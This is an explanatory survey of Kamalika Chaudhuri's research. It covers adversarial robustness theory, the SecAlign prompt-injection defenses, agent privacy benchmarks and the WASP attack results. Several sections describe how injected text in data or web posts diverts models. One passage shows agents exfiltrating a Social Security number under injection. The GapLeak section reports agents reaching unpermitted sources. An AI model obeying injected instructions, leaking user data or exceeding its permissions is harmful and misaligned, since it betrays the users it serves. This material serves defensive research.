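*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues including Chaudhuri, argued that neural networks need not lose accuracy on ordinary images to resist adversarial examples. Training for such resistance had usually made networks less accurate, and some researchers had concluded that this trade-off was inevitable.

Yang and colleagues began by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class in four datasets. Distance here means the largest change to any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat are less than 2r apart, the picture halfway between them is within r of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. Robustness at radius r therefore requires classes at least 2r apart.

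| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Twice the radius | Smallest gap between training images | Smallest gap from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

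The gaps are large enough in all four datasets, though SVHN has much less room to spare than the others. The SVHN training figure leaves out three of the 73,257 examples because they were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few such images.

The next step is a proof that when two classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. It compares the distances from the input x to the two classes:

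f(x) = [dist(x, negative class) − dist(x, positive class)] / 2r,

and predicts the sign of f. Moving x changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so f changes by at most 1/r times that length. (A function with such a limit near the data is *locally Lipschitz*, a precise form of smoothness.) At a positive example, the distance to the positive class is zero and the distance to the negative class is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. No move shorter than r can bring it down to zero.

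In a one-dimensional case, every negative example is at 0, every positive example is at 1, and r is 0.4. The classes are 1 apart, more than the 0.8 required. The classifier's boundary is at 0.5, and f(1) = 1/0.8 = 1.25. If an attacker moves a positive example to 0.6, it is 0.6 from the negative class and 0.4 from the positive one, so f is 0.25 and the prediction remains correct. By symmetry, a negative example moved to 0.4 is also classified correctly. A classifier with its boundary at 0.95 would be just as accurate on the original examples, but moving a positive example by 0.06 would make it misclassify that example. At r = 0.5, the ranges within which an attacker can move the two classes meet, and no classifier can be robust on both.

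Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had constructed a distribution in which high accuracy forces low robustness, but its classes overlap and the attack must be at least as large as the distance between the class averages. Image datasets do not meet these conditions, because their classes are widely separated and the attack radii are small.

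Experiments suggested that overfitting is part of the problem in training. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 93.8% of test images correctly without attack and none under attack. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, gave 83.5% accuracy without attack and 43.5% under attack. But the same network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, so it had learned to resist attacks mainly on images it had already seen. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly disables parts of the network during training, helped some methods. With TRADES, which penalizes a network for changing its output near training images, dropout raised accuracy on SVHN from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack and from 91.9% to 94.1% without attack. Dropout did not improve the accuracy of adversarial training under attack on CIFAR-10.

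### From existence to learning

The classifier in the proof measures the distance to every possible member of a class, whereas a learner has only a sample. The main objection to the argument is therefore that a robust classifier may exist without any algorithm being able to find it from a finite amount of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) supports this objection with a theorem about a family of artificial data distributions. Each distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and an algorithm can always learn a classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family. One feature always reveals the label, which makes ordinary accuracy easy to achieve, but a robust classifier must use other features, whose relation to the label differs from one distribution to the next.

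The theorem weakens the inference from "a robust classifier exists" to "training methods are at fault", though it does not show that photographs behave like this family. The large difference in accuracy between attacked training images and attacked test images doesn't show that training methods are at fault either, because a shortage of data would produce the same difference.

Chaudhuri's own work supports part of the objection. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies classes that a straight boundary can separate with a distance of at least r on each side. When that distance is no greater than r, learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one. For any algorithm, there is a distribution on which its expected robust error after n examples is at least proportional to d/n, where d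 is the number of features. On the same distribution, a standard method that looks for the widest gap has an ordinary error proportional to 1/n. Going from 10 features to 1,000 can therefore multiply the data needed for robustness by 100 without changing the data needed for accuracy. This is because many boundaries separate the classes, but only one stays r away from both, and finding it requires examples close to the edge of each class.

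The result changes if the classes are separated by an extra margin γ beyond r. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave an algorithm whose robust error is then at most proportional to (D/γ)²/n, where D is the overall spread of the data. The bound now depends on the number of features only through D, and halving γ quadruples the data needed for the same guarantee. The algorithm processes one example at a time, finds the worst shift within r, and corrects the boundary if the shifted example falls on the wrong side.

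All four image datasets have spare room in this sense, but the theorem requires a straight boundary with room on both sides, and a gap between the nearest images of two classes does not guarantee one. For neural networks, the separation argument therefore shows that robustness and accuracy are compatible, but not how much data it takes to achieve both.

Separation also helps with decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions that a person can follow. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) proved bounds on the tree size needed for separated data and gave the first tree-learning algorithm with guarantees of accuracy, robustness and interpretability together.

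### Hostile text

An image classifier should treat images within a small distance of each other alike. Text has no comparable distance, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and an attacker who controls a web page can add any number of paragraphs. An instruction's wording is also not enough to tell whether it is hostile. A request to forward a file is legitimate if the user types it, but it is a prompt injection if a stranger hides it in an email that the model reads. A defense therefore has to make the model treat text according to its source and carry out the user's instruction whatever the other text contains.

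Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, identified another difference between image classifiers and language models. A classifier chooses among a few labels, so making the right one more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, so training it to give a good response may barely affect the probability of a particular bad one. Earlier defenses such as StruQ trained models only on good responses. Chen and colleagues suspected that this was why those defenses still failed against optimized attacks, in which a program searches for the most effective wording.

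SecAlign trains on both kinds of response. It starts from a public collection of tasks, each with an instruction, some data to work on and a good response. One task might ask for a program that checks whether a number is prime. SecAlign takes the instruction from another, randomly chosen task, such as a question about dinosaurs, and adds it to the end of the data. The desired response y₊ is the program, and the undesired response y₋ is the answer about dinosaurs. Both are already in the collection, so nobody has to write or rate responses.

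The training method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)) ] ).

Here x is the input with the injection, π and π₀ are the model's probabilities during and before training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the desired response gains probability relative to the undesired one. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training makes the undesired response e²⁰ times less likely and leaves the desired one's probability unchanged, the loss falls to about 0.13. Comparing with π₀ discourages the model from moving far from its original behavior.

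Chen and colleagues tested five models. To measure utility, they had another language model judge how often each model's answers to 805 ordinary requests were better than a reference model's. To measure security, they counted how often an injection in 208 of these requests made the response begin with a word the attacker chose. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack of each type.

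| Model | Utility before and after | Handwritten attacks before and after | Optimized attacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 67.0%, 69.2% | 59%, 0% | 89%, 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 85.4%, 85.9% | 51%, 0% | 97%, 8% |
| Llama-7B | 55.5%, 56.1% | 75%, 0% | 97%, 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.2%, 72.9% | 89%, 0% | 95%, 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 69.5%, 68.9% | 90%, 0% | 98%, 9% |

Under the same optimized attacks, StruQ's worst results ranged from 27% to 60%. These attacks targeted the models after defensive training, which makes the test more demanding, but their goal of making a model print one word was narrow. On a benchmark with about 9,100 different injections, attacks on Llama3-8B-Instruct with the defense succeeded 6.5% of the time when the injection came at the end of the data, as in training, and 11% when it came at the start. Without the defense, the rates were 64%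 and 55%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by two to three points for the two models tested.

One of the optimized attacks was an adaptation of AdvPrompter, which is often linked to Chaudhuri but is not her work. In *AdvPrompter* (2024), Anselm Paulus, Arman Zharmagambetov, Chuan Guo, Brandon Amos and Yuandong Tian, working at Meta, trained one language model to write jailbreaks for another. Zharmagambetov and Guo were also Chaudhuri's co-authors on SecAlign. In the AdvPrompter experiments, fine-tuning a model to refuse AdvPrompter's prompts made it more resistant to that attack while its MMLU score stayed high. This is weaker evidence of safety than resistance to a new attack would be, because AdvPrompter also supplied the training examples.

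### SecAlign on larger models

The SecAlign paper noted that its utility tests contained only one legitimate instruction each, so the effect on more complicated inputs was unknown. Chen, Zharmagambetov, David Wagner and Guo (2025) later applied the method to a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *Meta-SecAlign*, a paper Chaudhuri did not co-author. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, the share of tasks completed without any attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. On WASP, a web-browsing benchmark that Chaudhuri helped create, it fell from 62.2% to 45.9%. Attacks on the SecAlign model never succeeded on AgentDojo, but that may partly be because the model could complete so few tasks of any kind.

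They traced part of the failure to where SecAlign placed the injections. Because they always came at the end, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. An agent's input often begins with general rules from the developer and ends with the user's request, so the model ignored the user and returned nothing. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the start of the data. It also replaces the collection's old responses with ones the model itself wrote before the defensive training, so that training does not push it toward another model's style. On AgentDojo, either change alone left the completion rate at 15.5%, while both together raised it to 84.5%. That is higher than the rate without any defense, though the other models they tested showed no such gain. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. On WASP, Meta-SecAlign completed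 59.5% of tasks, and no attack achieved its final goal.

These low rates come from fixed attacks, and the defense still requires software that correctly marks which text is untrusted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for the defended model remain effective. In their own test, one such attack succeeded 47% of the time against the 70B model. Later attacks have also been effective, including a 2025 attack by Yuxin Wen, Chaudhuri, Guo and others.

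## What agents disclose and obey, and her views on the risks

In *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, a talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Chaudhuri (2025) argued that privacy research now also has to address how agents use the sensitive information they can access. Around 2015, researchers trained classifiers on sensitive data and tried to keep the models from leaking it. An agent that files someone's travel receipts, however, can read that person's whole mailbox. Her standard is *data minimization*, the rule that an agent uses sensitive information only where the task requires it. For example, an agent should enter its user's Social Security number on a tax return but leave it out of an expense claim.

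Differential privacy cannot enforce this rule, because it hides individual records, and a tax return has to contain the exact number. Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on the task and the recipient, so researchers have to give agents tasks and watch what they do.

Chaudhuri also said that the problems had become "more serious and more real". In her team's benchmarks, agents mishandle private information and follow hostile instructions. But the benchmarks use invented people and copies of websites, so they do not show how much harm agents cause in practice, or whether it exceeds the harm from leaked training data.

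### Data minimization in web agents

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark Chaudhuri co-authored, gives web agents 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share and review code. Each task comes with an instruction and a private text, such as a chat or an email thread, that contains both the information the agent needs and sensitive facts it does not need. In one task, the agent reads a chat in which coworkers discuss a proposed code change and a colleague's upcoming absence. It should then write a comment approving the change without mentioning the absence.

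Nobody attacks the agent in these tests. GPT-4o checks the text of every action and records a leak if any of the unneeded sensitive facts appears. The leakage rate is the share of tasks with a leak. Zharmagambetov and colleagues then added a defense to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The defense warned the agent that the private text might contain information it should not use, listed the sensitive categories and gave worked examples.

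| Model | Leakage before and after the defense | Tasks completed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2%, 8.5% | 45.5%, 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9%, 17.9% | 34.1%, 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2%, 10.6% | 48.0%, 42.3% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 11.8%, 7.7% | 33.3%, 29.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.8%, 6.1% | 40.2%, 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8%, 6.5% | 35.0%, 30.9% |

Since the agents completed fewer than half of the tasks, some of them may have avoided leaks only by failing early.

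In her talk, Chaudhuri said that system prompts "did not help very much", but the table shows a larger effect. Leakage fell by about a third for Claude and by about three-quarters for GPT-4o, and task completion fell by two to six percentage points. Her remark fits the breakdown by type of task better, because most of the improvement came from one kind of long text, Reddit posts. Before the defense, at least one model leaked on 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, and afterward on 18. On the other 150 tasks, the number fell only from 73 to 55.

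The paper also argues that asking a model whether it may share a fact overestimates how well an agent built on that model protects privacy. For GPT-4o-mini, it compares a score of 89% from asking with 34% from watching the agent. But 34% is that agent's task completion rate in the main results, and the figures for the other four models also match their completion rates, so the paper seems to have used the wrong column. With the privacy scores from the main results, asking is still an unreliable guide to behavior, but it does not always overestimate privacy. It does for GPT-4o (91.5% against 63.8%) and GPT-4o-mini (89.0% against 54.1%), but the two scores are close for GPT-4 Turbo, and asking underestimates privacy for both Llama models.

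### What assistants reveal from memory

An assistant that remembers past conversations has much more information it could mishandle than one that sees a single chat. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark Chaudhuri co-authored, tests such assistants using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, under which sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting. For example, a fact that a doctor needs may be inappropriate to share with a landlord.

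The benchmark has 10 invented people, with an average of 147 remembered facts and 46 tasks each. In every task, the assistant writes a message to someone, such as a loan officer or an emergency room. GPT-5 labeled facts as necessary or inappropriate for each message. It did this in three roles: a person who guards privacy strictly, one who weighs costs and benefits, and one who is unconcerned. The benchmark uses a label only if all the answers agree. A typical task has about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

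The violation rate is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once where it should not, across all tasks and five attempts at each. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that it includes. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but its completeness was only 43.9%. Qwen-3 32B had a violation rate of 69.1% and completeness of 57.6%. Mireshghallah and colleagues see a trade-off between limiting violations and including necessary facts, but GPT-5 came within about one point of Qwen's completeness with a violation rate of only 25.1%. GPT-5's result may be biased in its favor because it also supplied the labels.

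These rates measure exposure over long use. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. Small risks add up. For example, a fact with a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in any one message has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 200 independent messages.

Models often picked the right subject but shared too much about it. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts and 14% of the unnecessary ones. Stricter prompts made it reveal fewer facts of both kinds. Letting a model reason before answering worked better. In a comparison of two versions of Qwen-3 30B, reasoning reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

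Training may help more than prompting. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a new training method kept a small model's violations on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without it. Completeness matters too, because a model that reveals nothing has no violations.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided the benchmark partly because much of the released data has empty labels, which makes results hard to reproduce. The benchmark's design explains some of the empty labels, since the averages imply that about 38% of fact-task pairs have no agreed label.

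CIMemories counts a fact as revealed only if the message states it in full, which misses subtler leaks. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight models to keep a random number secret and then gave them unrelated requests. (The paper lists Chaudhuri, a co-author, at Google DeepMind and notes that she did the work at Meta.) All eight refused to state the secret when asked. But a model keeping a number secret tends to avoid it in other responses, and a program trained on the model's outputs can detect the pattern. In the attacker's best case, such programs recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6.

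Fairoze and colleagues conclude that "more capable models leak more". The evidence for a general trend is limited because it comes mainly from eight models, two of which leaked far less than the rest. The attack also requires knowing the secret's length, and open-ended requests revealed almost nothing.

### Prompt injection and "security by incompetence"

WASP, which Chaudhuri and four colleagues introduced in 2025, adds an attacker. The agent works for an honest user on copies of GitLab and Reddit, where the attacker can do only what an ordinary member can, such as writing a post or a comment. The attacker cannot change the page layout or see inside the agent. WASP has 21 damaging goals, including deleting the user's project, taking over an account and harassing another member. Combining each goal with two user requests and two styles of injection gives 84 cases. Some earlier tests instead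 gave the attacker a whole website, or counted an attack as successful if the model printed a harmless phrase.

The benchmark measures two outcomes. An agent is *diverted* if a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions judges that the agent has started to pursue the attacker's goal. The attack is *complete* if a program finds the intended damage on the website at the end. The table gives the results for agents without a defensive system prompt.

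| Model | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| o1, first setup | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| o1, second setup | 58.3% | 15.5% |

Both o1 setups used OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to prioritize the user's instructions over text from web pages. A system prompt that warned of hostile instructions roughly halved diversions for GPT-4o but made little difference for Claude.

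In her talk, Chaudhuri called the gap between the two columns "security by incompetence". A step-by-step review of GPT-4o's behavior found that its first action served the attacker in nearly half of the cases, but that it then often clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's task. The WASP paper warned that more capable agents might therefore be more dangerous unless defenses improved.

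The main evidence for this in 2025 came from o1, which completed 19% to 27% of the attacks that diverted it, compared with 4% to 10% for the other models in the table. General ability does not fully explain the difference, because o1 completed only slightly more ordinary web tasks than GPT-4o (21% compared with 19%). The models also used different software to connect to the browser.

Agents have since become far more competent. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two standard agents on an audited version of WebArena, the same collection of ordinary tasks. One used only a browser and completed 55.1% of the tasks. The other could also send commands directly to the websites and completed 66.7%. On WASP, attacks succeeded 25.5% of the time against the browser agent and 16.2% against the other, so the agent that completed more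 tasks was also harder to attack. These are aggregate rates. If they count only completed attacks, the browser agent did worse than any agent in the 2025 table, but if they include diversions, both rates are lower than most of the 2025 figures.

Other results suggest that risk does not simply rise with capability. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, prompt injections succeeded against six leading models in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Training against injections can also help, as it did for the improved version of SecAlign on WASP.

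Chaudhuri's later work provides the clearest support for the warning. Fairoze and colleagues gave personal assistants an invented Social Security number to remember. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed it when asked directly. Under a prompt injection, however, Claude passed on all nine digits in disguised form in 52 of 70 trials, and Gemini did so in 29 of 70. This attack works only if the model can follow precise instructions over several steps, which the agents of 2025 often failed to do.

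The warning has therefore held in part. Agents' incompetence no longer offers much protection, but how easily an attacker can divert an agent also depends on its training and design. WASP is becoming less useful for testing this, because its attacks are fixed and newer models recognize them. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, asked models to inspect web pages for injections, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every one from WASP. That is easier than ignoring an injection in the middle of a task, but an attacker today would write something less obvious.

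### Enforcing security outside the model

AgentDAM's defense and SecAlign both try to make the model behave better. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., May 2026), Chaudhuri and 13 other researchers argue that this is not enough, and that developers should treat the model as untrusted and make the surrounding software enforce security. Explicit rules would specify which actions the agent may take and where information may go, and a separate program would check each action before it happens. The check would work the same way whether a forbidden action came from an injection, a mistake or a misaligned goal. The paper sets aside deception within models and existential risk, so it does not reveal Chaudhuri's views on either.

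The argument rests partly on experience with image classifiers, whose defenses attackers repeatedly broke, and with language models, where attackers have done the same without much extra effort. Language models also receive the user's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream of tokens, and nothing guarantees that they will keep the two apart. Training can make a bad action rare, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an earlier paper that Chaudhuri co-authored, calls such a guarantee "conditional and statistical". It depends on the inputs, which an attacker can choose. People can inspect explicit rules and check them against a specification. If the rules are correctly enforced, making them stricter never allows something that they previously blocked.

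*GapLeak* (2026) supports this position with evidence about privacy. An agent told to use as little information as possible can still reach more sensitive sources. When agents lacked something they needed for a task, they went to sources they had no permission to use, and misleading guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they had collected. Telling agents to stay within their permissions only partly reduced the disclosures and also lowered task success.

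The main difficulty is writing the rules. The developer of a phone app knows what the app will do and can list the permissions it needs. An agent receives a new request in ordinary language each time and may discover what it needs only as it works. It is easy to write a rule that a Social Security number may go on a tax return and nowhere else, but much harder to write rules for a request like "deal with my inbox". Some tasks also require an agent to follow instructions from a web page, such as the documentation for a service it needs to use. Words such as "sensitive" also have no fixed meaning, as the missing labels in CIMemories illustrate.

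Christodorescu and colleagues concede this point, describing the task of turning ordinary language into exact, verifiable rules as an open research problem. A language model could write the rules, but that would bring back the unreliability the rules are meant to remove. Even perfect enforcement fails if the rules do not capture what the user meant. Their case against relying on the model alone is therefore stronger than their case that outside enforcement can already protect open-ended agents.

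They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will get around any outside control. They attribute recent failures to developers applying known security principles incompletely, and they do not think these failures show that containment is impossible. They accept that applying the principles fully is difficult.

Chow and colleagues' own agent, Baya, shows how far outside enforcement can go at present. It turns the user's request into a complete program before reading anything on the live website, so text on the site cannot add new actions. No WASP attack diverted it, and it completed 77.8% of ordinary tasks, more than either standard agent. But people had to build a trusted interface for each website by hand, and a dishonest seller's text could still influence which product the agent buys. Baya also cannot handle a request to find and follow the instructions in an email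 from the boss, because the steps are unknown until the agent reads the email. An earlier analysis found no tasks of this kind in WebArena, so the completion rate does not reflect this limitation.
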